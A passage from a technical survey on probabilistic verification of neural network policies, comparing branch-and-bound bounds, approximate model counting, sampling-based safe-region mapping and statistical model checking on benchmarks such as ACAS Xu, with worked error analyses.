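| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All three exact rates lie within the bounds, which is a useful check on both programs. The running times understate how much faster the bounds are to compute, because Boetius and colleagues computed them on a four-core processor from 2013 without a graphics card, while ProVe_SLR ran on a much newer machine with one.

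The program also ran for up to a minute on each of the 36 networks to which property 2 applies. The final bounds were on average 1.9 percentage points apart. The 99% confidence intervals from the original counting paper were wider, averaging 2.83 points, and each took about four hours to compute. Unlike those intervals, the certain bounds are narrow enough to rank some of the networks. For example, network 5,7 has a violation rate of at least 1.99%, and ten other networks have upper bounds below that.

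Sampling can still be the better choice for an upper bound. On 20 of the 36 networks, the sampling-based method ε-ProVe gave a tighter upper bound, at 99.9% confidence, than the method that gives certain bounds could prove in a minute.

### Why the last fraction of a point takes so long

The bounds tighten quickly at first and then more slowly, and how much they slow depends largely on the number of inputs. Suppose a program divides each of d inputs into k steps, which makes k^d small boxes. A smooth border between safe and unsafe inputs passes through roughly k^(d−1) of them, and these boxes stay undecided. They make up about 1/k of the region. Halving that share requires doubling k, which multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(d−1), or by 2 with two inputs, 16 with five and 256 with nine.

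The ACAS Xu results fit this estimate fairly well. An hour is 360 times as long as 10 seconds, so with five inputs the gap between the bounds should shrink by a factor of about 360^(1/4), or 4.4. For network 4,3, it shrank from 2.75 points to 0.63, a factor of 4.4. For network 5,8, the factor was 5.4. The gap for network 4,9 shrank much more, by a factor of about 16, perhaps because its violations occupy a small part of the region. At the estimated rate, halving the remaining gap for network 4,3 would take about 16 hours on the same computer.

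Random sampling doesn't have this problem, since its error depends only on the number of samples. With many inputs, a bound that holds with certainty therefore takes far more computing time than a statistical bound of the same width.

### Inputs that are not evenly spread

All the rates so far assume that every part of the region is equally likely. Branch and bound can use other distributions with almost no change, because proving that a box is safe doesn't depend on how likely its inputs are. The program only adds up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their volumes.

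This method requires a formula for the probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. Boetius and colleagues list other distributions that work, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how some variables depend on others. Correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs have no such formula, but they can be written as a linear transformation of independent ones. The program adds this transformation to the network as an extra first layer and splits the independent inputs. If the region isn't a box, the program can enclose it in one and divide the probability of a violation inside the region by the probability of the region.

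The choice of input distribution can change whether a network passes. Boetius and colleagues tested networks that predict whether a person has a high salary. The rule was that the chance of a positive prediction for women had to be at least 85% of the chance for men. The three input distributions came from an earlier benchmark and gave some probability to impossible values, such as negative ages. Boetius and colleagues proved that one network passed under all three distributions. When they restricted the inputs to realistic values, they proved that the same network failed under two of them.

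### Cutting along the border

Halving boxes wastes effort when the cuts fall far from the border between safe and unsafe inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose better cuts. The program repeatedly takes the undecided region with the highest probability, runs the network on sample points from it and keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to breaking the rule. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that divides the region into boxes with similar outputs. The edges of these boxes tend to follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs, so the program can prove large boxes entirely safe or entirely unsafe in one step.

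The program then checks each box with CROWN, a method for bounding a network's output that Boetius and colleagues also use. The paper calls the boxes shown to be wholly safe or wholly unsafe "probabilistic hulls". The program uses the samples only to choose where to cut, so an unlucky sample can slow it down without making its bounds wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the new program's upper and lower bounds on the violation probability were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart, compared with 4.6 to 12 points for ProbStar, an earlier method that only works for ReLU networks. The new program was also faster on every network. For network 2,2, its bounds were 0.8% and 7.6%, and ProbStar's were 2.0% and 10.7%. The new program's upper bound, which matters most for showing that a policy is safe, was lower than ProbStar's on all nine networks. ProbStar's lower bound was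 higher on eight of them, so combining the two methods would give a narrower range on those eight than either gives alone.

These figures can't be compared with the earlier table because the input distribution and the definition of an unsafe output are both different. Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas the original property 2 is violated when it has the highest.

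They also report that basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This method is weaker than the program of Boetius and colleagues, which chooses its splits more carefully. A timeout only means that some undecided box was still above the chosen size, and the bounds at that point would still have been valid. In another test, on networks with a different type of neuron, they did report the bounds that basic branch and bound had reached after 30 minutes. For network 3,6, these were 22.6 points apart, compared with 6.8 for the regression-tree method after 20 minutes. For network 3,1, the gaps were almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.4 points, but the regression trees took 68 seconds instead of 1,413.

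The method did less well with more inputs. The tests used two networks that control a simulated rocket landing, with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and checked two safety rules on each. The program finished in 13 to 34 seconds, but the bounds were 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points apart. ProbStar's were wider still, at 36 to 83 points. A gap of 65 points leaves it largely unclear whether the controller is safe. Part of that gap comes from a setting that stopped the program from splitting regions with a probability below one in a thousand, so a longer run could have narrowed it.

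### The size and shape of the problem

The number of neurons seems to affect running time less than the number of inputs does. Boetius and colleagues used US census data to build tests in which networks predict a person's income from one to eight facts about them. With a network of ten neurons, their program checked a fairness rule in under 30 minutes for up to seven inputs, but didn't finish within an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations. Running the network on every combination was faster for up to three inputs.

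They then kept four inputs and enlarged the network to as many as 10,000 neurons in one layer, or to ten layers of ten neurons each. The running time hardly changed. This doesn't show that large networks are easy to analyze in general, because the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, and their borders between "yes" and "no" may have been just as simple. A task that needs a large network could produce a more complicated border, with more undecided boxes along it.

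In one of the salary tests, the program checked a network in 56 seconds under the original distribution but couldn't finish in 15 minutes when the inputs were restricted to realistic values. The paper attributes this to the network's border, which is intricate in a part of the region that the restriction made much more probable.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

A camera image has thousands of inputs, too many to split one by one, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's neurons instead. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. The program picks a neuron that could do either and considers the two cases separately. The neuron is linear within each case, so the limits on the network's output become tighter. Once every neuron is fixed this way, the whole network is linear and the limits are exact. This process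 ends because a network has finitely many neurons, whereas splitting inputs may only approach the answer. However, the number of cases can double with each neuron, so a large network may take too long to analyze.

Wang and Tsiotras report that their method consistently beat earlier ones on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs. Their tests included image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 values each).

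The disadvantage is that each neuron cuts the input region along a slanted plane, so the pieces are no longer boxes. The probability of a piece with many slanted sides is hard to calculate. For Gaussian inputs, the calculation reduces to a standard one, though it usually needs numerical approximation when there are many sides. For other distributions, the paper suggests numerical integration or random sampling. If the program uses sampling, its bounds hold only at a given confidence level, even though the proofs about the network are exact.

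## What do approximate counting and mapping unsafe regions add to sampling?

Random sampling measures most violation rates quickly, but it needs many samples when violations are very rare, and it doesn't show where they are. Two kinds of methods are meant to address these limits without all the computation a proof requires. Approximate counting estimates the number of violations from a small, randomly chosen part of the input region. Mapping divides the region into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe, usually allowing a small error.

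### Counting the solutions of a formula

Approximate counting for neural networks began with binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is −1 or +1. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) encodes a network and a property of it as a single logical formula. Each input with the property corresponds to a solution of the formula, so violations can be counted by counting the formula's solutions, a task called "model counting".

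A binarized neuron is easy to write in logic because it only compares a count with a threshold. For example, it might switch on exactly when at least two of its three inputs are on. The program writes each comparison as a small sorting circuit, whose helper variables can inflate the number of solutions. In one of the paper's examples, the condition that two inputs are both on has one solution, but its circuit has a spare output that can take either value, so the formula has two. Baluta and colleagues therefore count only the distinct settings of the network's inputs.

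Some of their tests have 96 free input bits, or about 8 × 10^28 possible inputs, so listing all the solutions is infeasible. The counter shrinks the problem with random parity constraints. Each constraint takes a random subset of the input bits and requires the number of ones among them to be even or odd, chosen at random. Any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so one constraint keeps about half of the solutions. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) describes a set of l such constraints as sorting the solutions into 2^l nearly equal buckets. The counter lists the solutions in one bucket with an ordinary logic solver and multiplies their number by 2^l to estimate the total.

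Suppose a formula has a million solutions. Fourteen constraints divide them into 16,384 buckets of about 61 solutions each. If the chosen bucket has 58, the estimate is 58 × 16,384, or about 950,000, which is 5% too low.

The buckets come out nearly equal because, for any two different inputs, whether one satisfies a random constraint is independent of whether the other does. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) calls this property crucial. A constraint therefore separates close neighbours as often as distant inputs, so a dense cluster of violations doesn't end up in one bucket. Independence between pairs also limits how much bucket sizes vary. If a bucket holds μ solutions on average, the standard deviation is at most √μ, which is 7.8 solutions, or 13%, in the example. To raise confidence, the counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median, as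 in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013).

### Relative and absolute error

Write N for the true number of solutions and r for the estimate. With confidence 1 − δ, the counter guarantees that

N / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) · N

Approximate counting limits the relative error, whereas Hoeffding's bound limits the error in percentage points. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default, so their estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% confidence. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate can range from 28% to 90%, and a few hundred random samples would give a more precise one. If the true rate is one in a billion, the estimate lies between 0.56 and 1.8 in a billion, while random sampling would need several billion draws to find a few violations.

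The rarity of the solutions makes little difference to the counter, because it only has to find the number of constraints that leaves a small bucket. Greater precision is expensive, though, because it requires larger buckets. The 2024 paper gives the maximum bucket size as

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²

This is 72 solutions for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1. In tests by Baluta and colleagues, the smaller ε took about 16 times as long but changed the estimates by about 10% or less, so the real errors were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows.

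The experiments covered 84 networks with up to 53,010 parameters, and the counter solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within a limit of 24 hours each. Most of the failures came from the deepest network design. The smallest nonzero share in the results is 0.15%, which a million random inputs would measure to within 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence. The experiments show that the counter works, but they don't include the very rare violations for which it has the clearest advantage.

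*Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, gives an example of errors too rare for sampling to find reliably. Its tool, VerQ2, analyzes quantized networks, which round every number to a limited precision (8 bits in the paper's tests). For each feasible combination of neuron states, VerQ2 counts the inputs that lead to a wrong answer. In a network that detects Parkinson's disease from voice measurements, it found exactly 374 misclassified inputs in a region of 2,951,578,112. That is one in 7.9 million, so a million random draws would miss all of them 88% of the time.

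VerQ2 counted misclassifications exactly in 119 of 160 tests on the Parkinson's networks. The count was zero in 114 of those 119, a proof of safety that sampling cannot provide. In the other 41 tests, VerQ2 gave only a lower bound.

Its speed advantage depends on how fast the alternatives can run the network. The five tests with a nonzero exact count took an average of 73.5 seconds, compared with an estimated 25 hours to run the network on every input. That estimate implies about 33,000 inputs per second. In a later paper, Marzari and colleagues ran the larger ACAS Xu networks on a million inputs in about 0.6 seconds. At that speed, trying all 2.95 billion inputs would take half an hour, and 73.5 seconds of random sampling would find about 15 of the 374 misclassifications.

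### Random halving

Parity constraints suit inputs made of bits. Most policies take continuous inputs, and their verifiers work on boxes, which a parity constraint would break into scattered points. The original counting paper by Marzari and colleagues therefore introduced CountingProVe, which cuts the region into boxes instead. One run works as follows:

1. The program tries to count the violations in the current box exactly and gives up after a fraction of a second.
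2. If the count isn't finished, the program samples the box and cuts it at the median of the violating points along one input, so that each side has about half of them.
3. It tosses a fair coin to choose which side to keep, and returns to step 1.
4. Once a count succeeds, after s cuts, the program multiplies it by 2^s and divides it by a safety factor of 2^β.

The method is valid even if the cuts are unequal. Suppose a box has 1,000 violations and a cut leaves 900 on one side and 100 on the other. A coin toss decides which side to keep, and doubling that side's count gives an estimate of either 1,800 or 200, so the average is 1,000. In general, each violation remains after s coin tosses with probability 2^−s and counts 2^s times if it does. The average estimate is therefore the true violation rate p, and dividing by the safety factor lowers the average to 2^−β · p.

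The proof then uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that can't be negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Since p is 2^β times the average of the lowered estimate,

P(estimate from one run > p) ≤ 2^−β

The program makes t independent runs and reports the smallest estimate. This is too high only if all t estimates are, so

P(reported lower bound > p) ≤ 2^−βt

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350. With these values, the estimate from a single run is too high with probability at most 98.6%, but the smallest of 350 estimates is too high with probability at most 2^−7, or 0.78%.

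To get an upper bound on the violation rate, the program finds a lower bound on the safe rate in the same way and subtracts it from 100%. The paper states that the resulting interval is correct with the same confidence as each bound alone, and reports 99%. But the interval is wrong if either bound is wrong, and the two failure probabilities can add up to 1.56%, so the proof supports 98.4% confidence. Using 383 runs per bound instead of 350 would be enough for 99%.

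The safety factor also makes the bounds looser. On a network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval of 19.39% to 84.35%. The factor of 2^−1.5 alone would lower 55.22% to 19.5%, so it accounts for almost all of the gap between the true rate and the lower bound. With β = 0.02, 350 runs took 34 minutes and gave a narrower interval of 54.13% to 57.5%.

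This looseness is a bigger problem when violations are rare. With β = 0.02, the average estimated safe rate for a network with no violations is 98.6%, so the upper bound on its violation rate is at least 1.4% on average, however good the cuts are. On five ACAS Xu networks that always obey a different property, the upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a β of about 0.0014 and at least 4,850 runs, each with its own series of cuts and an exact count. Random sampling can establish a 0.1% upper limit at 99% confidence with about 4,600 draws, if none of them finds a violation, and each draw runs the network only once.

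### The same network with random samples

CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the violation rate of ACAS Xu network 2,1 on property 2 between 0.45% and 5.01%. In the later paper, Marzari and colleagues ran the same network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found that 99.25% were safe, which gives a violation rate of 0.75%. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.0075 × 0.9925 / 1,000,000) = 0.0086 percentage points

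The 99% margin is about 2.6 times as large, or 0.022 points, so the interval runs from 0.73% to 0.77%. This interval is about 100 times narrower than CountingProVe's, and computing it took about 1/25,000 of the time. The two experiments used different computers, but that can't explain a difference this large.

For the three networks whose exact rates are known, the million samples also gave close estimates: 1.44% for network 4,3 (exact rate 1.43%), 0.15% for network 4,9 (exact rate 0.15%) and 2.26% for network 5,8 (exact rate 2.20%). The difference for network 5,8 is slightly larger than the 99% sampling margin of 0.04 percentage points, so rounding or a small difference in the set-up may have contributed.

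CountingProVe itself depends on sampling. On the ACAS Xu networks, it uses 3 million sample points to choose a cut. The first batch of points covers the whole region and would alone give a better estimate than the finished calculation.

At violation rates of around 1%, a method slower than sampling is worth running only if it provides something besides the rate. A map of the region shows where the policy is safe, but CountingProVe provides nothing beyond the rate because each run discards everything except one small box.

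### Mapping safe boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe, from the later paper, builds such a map. It runs the network, with the extra layer whose output is negative for violations, on 3,500 random points from a box and notes the smallest and largest outputs. If the smallest is at least zero, the program labels the box safe. If the largest is negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box where a cut best separates the safe points from the unsafe ones, and repeats the test on both parts. It makes at most 18 splits in a row and leaves any box that is still mixed out of the safe map.

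A verifier also calculates a range of outputs for each box, but its range contains every possible output, so a "safe" label is a proof. The range from sampled points is usually too narrow, so it can miss a small pocket of violations. By Wilks's formula, 3,500 clean samples in each box give 99.9% confidence that none of up to 10,000 boxes labeled safe contains more than 0.5% violations.

Strictly, the 10,000 should include every box the program tests, not only those it returns, because each test is another chance to accept a bad box. With 3,500 samples, a box with more than 0.5% violations passes with probability at most 0.995^3500, or about 2.4 in 100 million, so the total chance of error stays below 0.1% for up to about 40,000 tests.

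On network 2,1, ε-ProVe took 26.9 seconds to return 2,462 safe boxes, which together cover 97.47% of the region. The safe rate was 99.25% in the random samples, so the boxes leave out about 1.8% of the safe inputs. The 2.53% of the region outside the boxes is more than three times as large as the set of violations, so most of it is also safe.

Marzari and colleagues checked the map of a smaller network, with two inputs, by running an exact counter on each of its 252 safe boxes. They found violations in only two boxes, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. (The paper gives the permitted rate as 0.05% at this point, which looks like a misprint for 0.5%, but both boxes meet either limit.)

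They also prove a lower bound on how much of the safe area the map covers. If the safe area consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k grid steps long, the map covers at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. The two lost steps are the partial steps at either end of a side. With k = 10, the guaranteed coverage is 64% for two inputs, 33% for five and 13% for nine.

Even this guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments, because it requires the permitted error to be smaller than the smallest box, with both measured as shares of the region. Otherwise, a large box that the program has labelled unsafe could contain a small safe area. The permitted error was 0.5%, and 18 splits can produce boxes more than a thousand times smaller than that. The tests measured high coverage, but another network might not match it.

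### Fewer boxes or proved boxes

Thousands of boxes are hard for an engineer to interpret. RF-ProVe, the decision-tree method whose candidate boxes often failed a retest on fresh samples, is designed to produce fewer. Marzari and colleagues train many shallow trees, each with at most five levels of splits, on a total of 20,000 labelled inputs. Each tree divides the region differently, so one tree may use a single large box for an area that another splits into several smaller ones. The program collects boxes that pass the retest until they cover a chosen share of the target set.

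These boxes can overlap, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose two boxes share most of their volume, and each has 0.5% violations, all in the part it doesn't share. The shared volume counts only once in the combined volume, while the violations add up, so the combined error rate is close to 1%. The paper's proof that the whole map has at most 0.5% errors treats the combined volume as the sum of the box volumes, which is true only if the boxes don't overlap. The measured errors were still no higher than 0.3%.

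PREMAP, an earlier tool, instead proves each of its regions, so its boxes contain no errors. It replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds, as branch-and-bound verifiers do, and splits the region until the bounds are conclusive for each part. It uses random samples only to estimate how much of the target set the boxes cover.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the methods on four tasks. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, CartPole balances a pole on a moving cart, LunarLander lands a simulated spacecraft, and Dubins rejoin steers an aircraft into formation. Coverage is the share of the target set inside the boxes, and error is the share of the boxes' volume outside the target set. The box counts come from the RF-ProVe paper.

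| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
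| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The survey calls the target sets "unsafe", but the formulas in the RF-ProVe paper define them as the inputs for which the network selects a particular output. The calculation is the same either way, but the table doesn't show how unsafe any of these policies are.

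The target coverage was 75% for CartPole and LunarLander and 90% for the other two tasks. Every method reached the target on every task except Dubins rejoin, and PREMAP took less than a minute and a half. An engineer who maps a policy once before deployment can easily wait that long, so there is little reason to accept errors for a faster result. Dubins rejoin is the only task where sampling achieved something that proof didn't. PREMAP stopped at 78.7% after almost 11 minutes, and ε-ProVe had memory problems at 85%. RF-ProVe reached the target in about a minute with far fewer boxes than either.

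### Using a map to block actions

A run-time filter, or shield, can enforce a rule about single decisions by checking whether the current input is in the specification's region and whether the chosen action is forbidden there. This check catches every violation of the rule as written. It doesn't need a map of unsafe regions, only the one run of the network that the system makes anyway.

A map is useful when the filter has to check more than the current input. If the sensors are noisy, the filter can check whether any input close to the measured one lies in an unsafe region. A robot can also use the map to plan a route that avoids situations where its policy is known to fail.

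The effect of gaps in the map depends on whether it covers unsafe or safe inputs. If a map contains 90% of the unsafe inputs and the filter blocks only those, the other 10% still get through, even if every box is proved. If the map covers safe inputs and the filter blocks everything outside it, gaps cause unnecessary interventions instead of violations. Another option is an outer bound on the unsafe set, which contains every unsafe input and some safe ones. The survey describes INVPROP, a tool that computes such bounds, but reports that it still has trouble with large policies.

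A filter based on the safe map of network 2,1 would intervene on 2.53% of the region. Inside the safe boxes, the guarantee still allows violations on 0.5% of the volume, or 0.49% of the whole region. The rate without a filter is 0.75%, so the guaranteed improvement is small. The actual improvement would probably be much larger, judging by the exact check on the two-input network, where 250 of the 252 boxes had no violations. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction would require a limit of about 0.077% violations per box, which takes about 21,000 samples for each box, six times as many as in the experiments.

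There is little experimental evidence on such filters for learned policies. The survey reports that shields that guarantee safety at run time have been demonstrated mainly in small environments with discrete states, and it gives no figures on how much such a map reduces violations.

### Retraining on violations

The other main use of a map is to improve the policy. The ε-retrain method starts some training episodes in areas where the policy has broken its rule, and does so less often as training goes on. A related approach estimates how much of the neighbourhood of the current state violates the rule and subtracts a penalty from the reward. Marzari and colleagues left retraining on mapped unsafe areas to future work in the ε-ProVe paper, and their survey lists it as a use without measuring the benefit.

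Experiments by Baluta and colleagues suggest that training on known failures doesn't reliably remove other failures. They trained four networks to recognize handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 100 pixels. For each of 30 test images, they estimated how many versions with up to two flipped pixels each network misclassified. They then retrained the networks on misclassified images that a standard attack had found. One method generated these images once before retraining, and the other generated new ones throughout retraining and used them for half of each batch.

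Two methods, four networks and two stages of training gave 16 retrained networks to compare with the originals. Eleven of them had more misclassified inputs than their originals. The largest relative increase was from an average of 518 per image to 961, and the largest relative decrease was from 664 to 549.

The counter's guarantee is too loose to confirm these differences. Each count may be wrong by a factor of 1.8, so two counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.24 to guarantee which is larger, and none of the 16 comparisons comes close. The estimates were probably more accurate than the guarantee requires, since changing ε hardly affected them in other tests. But an image of 100 pixels has only 5,051 versions with up to two flipped pixels, so running the networks on all of them would have given exact counts almost immediately.

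## How are violations counted over whole runs of a policy?

An operator of a robot or an aircraft wants to know how likely a whole run is to include a violation, and that probability can be high even when the violation rate per decision is low. If a policy breaks its rule on 0.1% of its decisions and the violations are independent, a run of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

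If violations are not independent across decisions, the rate per decision barely constrains the probability that a run contains a violation. A rate of 0.1% in runs of 1,000 decisions means an average of one violation per run. If every run has exactly one, that probability is 100%. If violations come in bursts of 50, it is at most 2%. If the policy fails at every step of one run in a thousand and in no others, it is 0.1%.

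### Why a run's decisions depend on each other

A robot that turns slightly too late ends up closer to the wall, which makes its next decision harder. Retraining also changes which states a policy reaches, so a violation rate measured on the old policy's states may not hold for the new one, even on the same task.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, measured safety per state and per run. At each state, they calculated a set containing every action the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly off, and checked whether the whole set stayed within safety margins. For a policy trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 98.4% of states passed, yet 15% of runs ended in a collision. A policy trained with RCPO, which limits the average amount of unsafe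 behaviour, passed on fewer states (97.4%) but collided in 4% of runs.

The states that failed the check were concentrated in runs that ended in a collision. For TD3, 14.8% of states failed in those runs, compared with 1.1% in successful runs. The same pattern appeared with all seven training methods in the study. The collision rates are imprecise (15 ± 7.6% for TD3 and 4 ± 4.9% for RCPO), so more runs could change the order of those two policies.

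Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, trained networks to imitate a slower planning program in simple games such as Pac-Man. They point out that a policy can be almost always correct and still make its mistakes at crucial moments, so they judged their networks by simulated games as well as by the usual error on a test set.

### Statistical model checking

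Statistical model checking treats each whole run as one yes-or-no trial, because runs with fresh random numbers are independent of each other even though the steps within a run are not. The standard procedure, described in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), is to simulate a model many times, evaluate a property on each run, and report the average with a confidence interval.

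The model is often a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Once a policy chooses the actions, only the random transitions between states remain, and the result is a Markov chain.

The property usually has a time limit, such as "no collision within 1,000 steps", so that the program can determine whether each run violates it. Without a limit, a run with no collision so far might still have one later, so the program would have to detect when a collision has become impossible. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this can require storing a large set of visited states, whereas ordinary simulation needs only a small, fixed amount of memory.

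The Hoeffding and exact binomial bounds apply as before, with runs in place of inputs. They don't depend on the number of states or on the length of a run, although longer runs take longer to simulate. Budde and colleagues calculate that with the exact method, 9,701 runs are always enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. D'Argenio and colleagues report that simulation can handle models with billions of states, for which methods that examine every state often run out of memory.

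### Wald's sequential test

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether the violation probability is above or below a threshold. The tester can then use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, which often needs far fewer runs than a test with a fixed sample size.

The tester names two probabilities, a good one p₀ and a bad one p₁. After n runs with k violations, the test compares how well the two explain the results:

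Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

This likelihood ratio, Λ, starts at 1. With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2%, each violation doubles it and each clean run multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.9899. The test stops with the answer "bad" when Λ reaches an upper limit A, or "good" when it falls to a lower limit B.

The limits follow from the error rates the tester will accept. Let α be the chance of answering "bad" when the true probability is p₀, and β the chance of answering "good" when it is p₁. Every sequence of results that ends in "good" is at most B times as likely under p₁ as under p₀, because the test only gives that answer once Λ ≤ B. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives

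β ≤ B · (1 − α)

The sequences that end in "bad" are at least A times as likely under p₁ as under p₀, so

1 − β ≥ A · α

Wald treated both as equalities, which gives B = β/(1 − α) and A = (1 − β)/α. If both error rates are 1%, B is 1/99 and A is 99.

If every run is clean, the test therefore ends when (0.98/0.99)^n falls to 1/99:

n = ln(99) / ln(0.99/0.98) = 4.5951 / 0.010152 = 452.6

A run of 453 clean runs is enough to choose a violation rate of 1% over 2%. Each violation doubles the evidence for 2%, and it takes about 68 more clean runs to cancel that doubling. Seven violations in a row multiply the evidence by 2^7, or 128, which is enough to end the test with the answer "bad".

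Treating the inequalities as equalities is slightly inaccurate, because Λ usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Either error rate can therefore be as high as 1/99, or 1.01%. Limits of 100 and 1/100 would keep both at or below 1%, and the test would then need 454 clean runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the policy's true violation probability. By Wald's approximation, the average is about 490 runs at 0.1%, about 1,450 at 1% and about 1,200 at 2%. It peaks at roughly 3,000 near 1.4%, where the evidence favours neither answer. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 3,100 runs regardless of the policy.

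A tester who allows no violations can rule out a violation rate of 2% with only 228 runs, since a policy with that rate would pass with probability 0.98^228, or just under 1%. But a policy with a 1% violation rate would fail that test 90% of the time. Wald's test accepts 99% of such policies but needs about twice as many clean runs.

If the true violation probability is between 1% and 2%, the test may give either answer, so the answer "good" doesn't show that the probability is at most 1%. Budde and colleagues therefore call the test sound only if users treat this gap as part of the result's margin of error. An operator whose limit is 1% should set p₁ to 1% and choose a smaller p₀.

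### Unsound intervals in existing tools

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever the true value is. They examined the default methods of 11 statistical model checking tools. Of the eight tools that can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five use a sound method by default. Of the ten that can keep simulating until the interval is narrow enough, only two do. PRISM, a widely used model checker, has an unsound default in both cases, and UPPAAL SMC has one only in the second case.

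A confidence interval for the violation probability can be wrong more often than it should be, both because the textbook formula uses an estimated standard error and because of the rule for when to stop sampling. Suppose a tool recalculates the textbook 95% interval after each run, starting with the hundredth, and stops once the interval extends no more than one percentage point either side of the estimate. If the true violation probability is 2%, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 runs contain no violations. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the tool stops at once and reports an interval containing only 0%. This case alone makes the interval wrong more than twice as often as the intended 5%.

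An exact interval doesn't fully solve the problem if the tool stops as soon as the interval is narrow, because the width depends on the estimate and this rule therefore favours some estimates over others. Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance from the worst case, a probability of 50%, which gives the 9,701 runs mentioned above. Hoeffding's bound would need 18,445. A tester who expects a small probability can save runs by first using part of the permitted error to find a rough interval, then calculating how many runs the worst value in that interval requires.

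Averages, such as the expected damage per run, are harder to bound than probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a rare outcome with a large value accounts for the whole average. The textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, mainly because most sets of 500 runs did not include the rare outcome.

If the cost has a known maximum, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of costs can be from the true one. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the upper limit on the average comes from replacing the lowest 1.36% of results with the maximum cost. The interval is never wider than the one from Hoeffding's inequality and can be half as wide. Without a known maximum, their practical method gives only a lower limit on the average cost, which is little help to safety testers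 because they need to know how high the cost could be.

### Deep statistical model checking

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to neural networks. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the trained network, takes the action it returns and draws the next state from the model's probabilities. The simulator does not need to analyze the network's weights, so the size of the network only affects how long each call takes.

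The experiments used Racetrack, a simplified driving problem on a grid. The car has a position and a velocity, and at each step a neural network chooses one of nine accelerations. The road is slippery, so with 20% probability the acceleration has no effect. A run ends when the car hits a wall or reaches the goal. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

The longer journal version, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), estimates the probability of a crash for each cell of the map when the car starts there at rest, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Most of these probabilities were below 10% on the smallest map, but they were above 50% over significant parts of the track on the other two.

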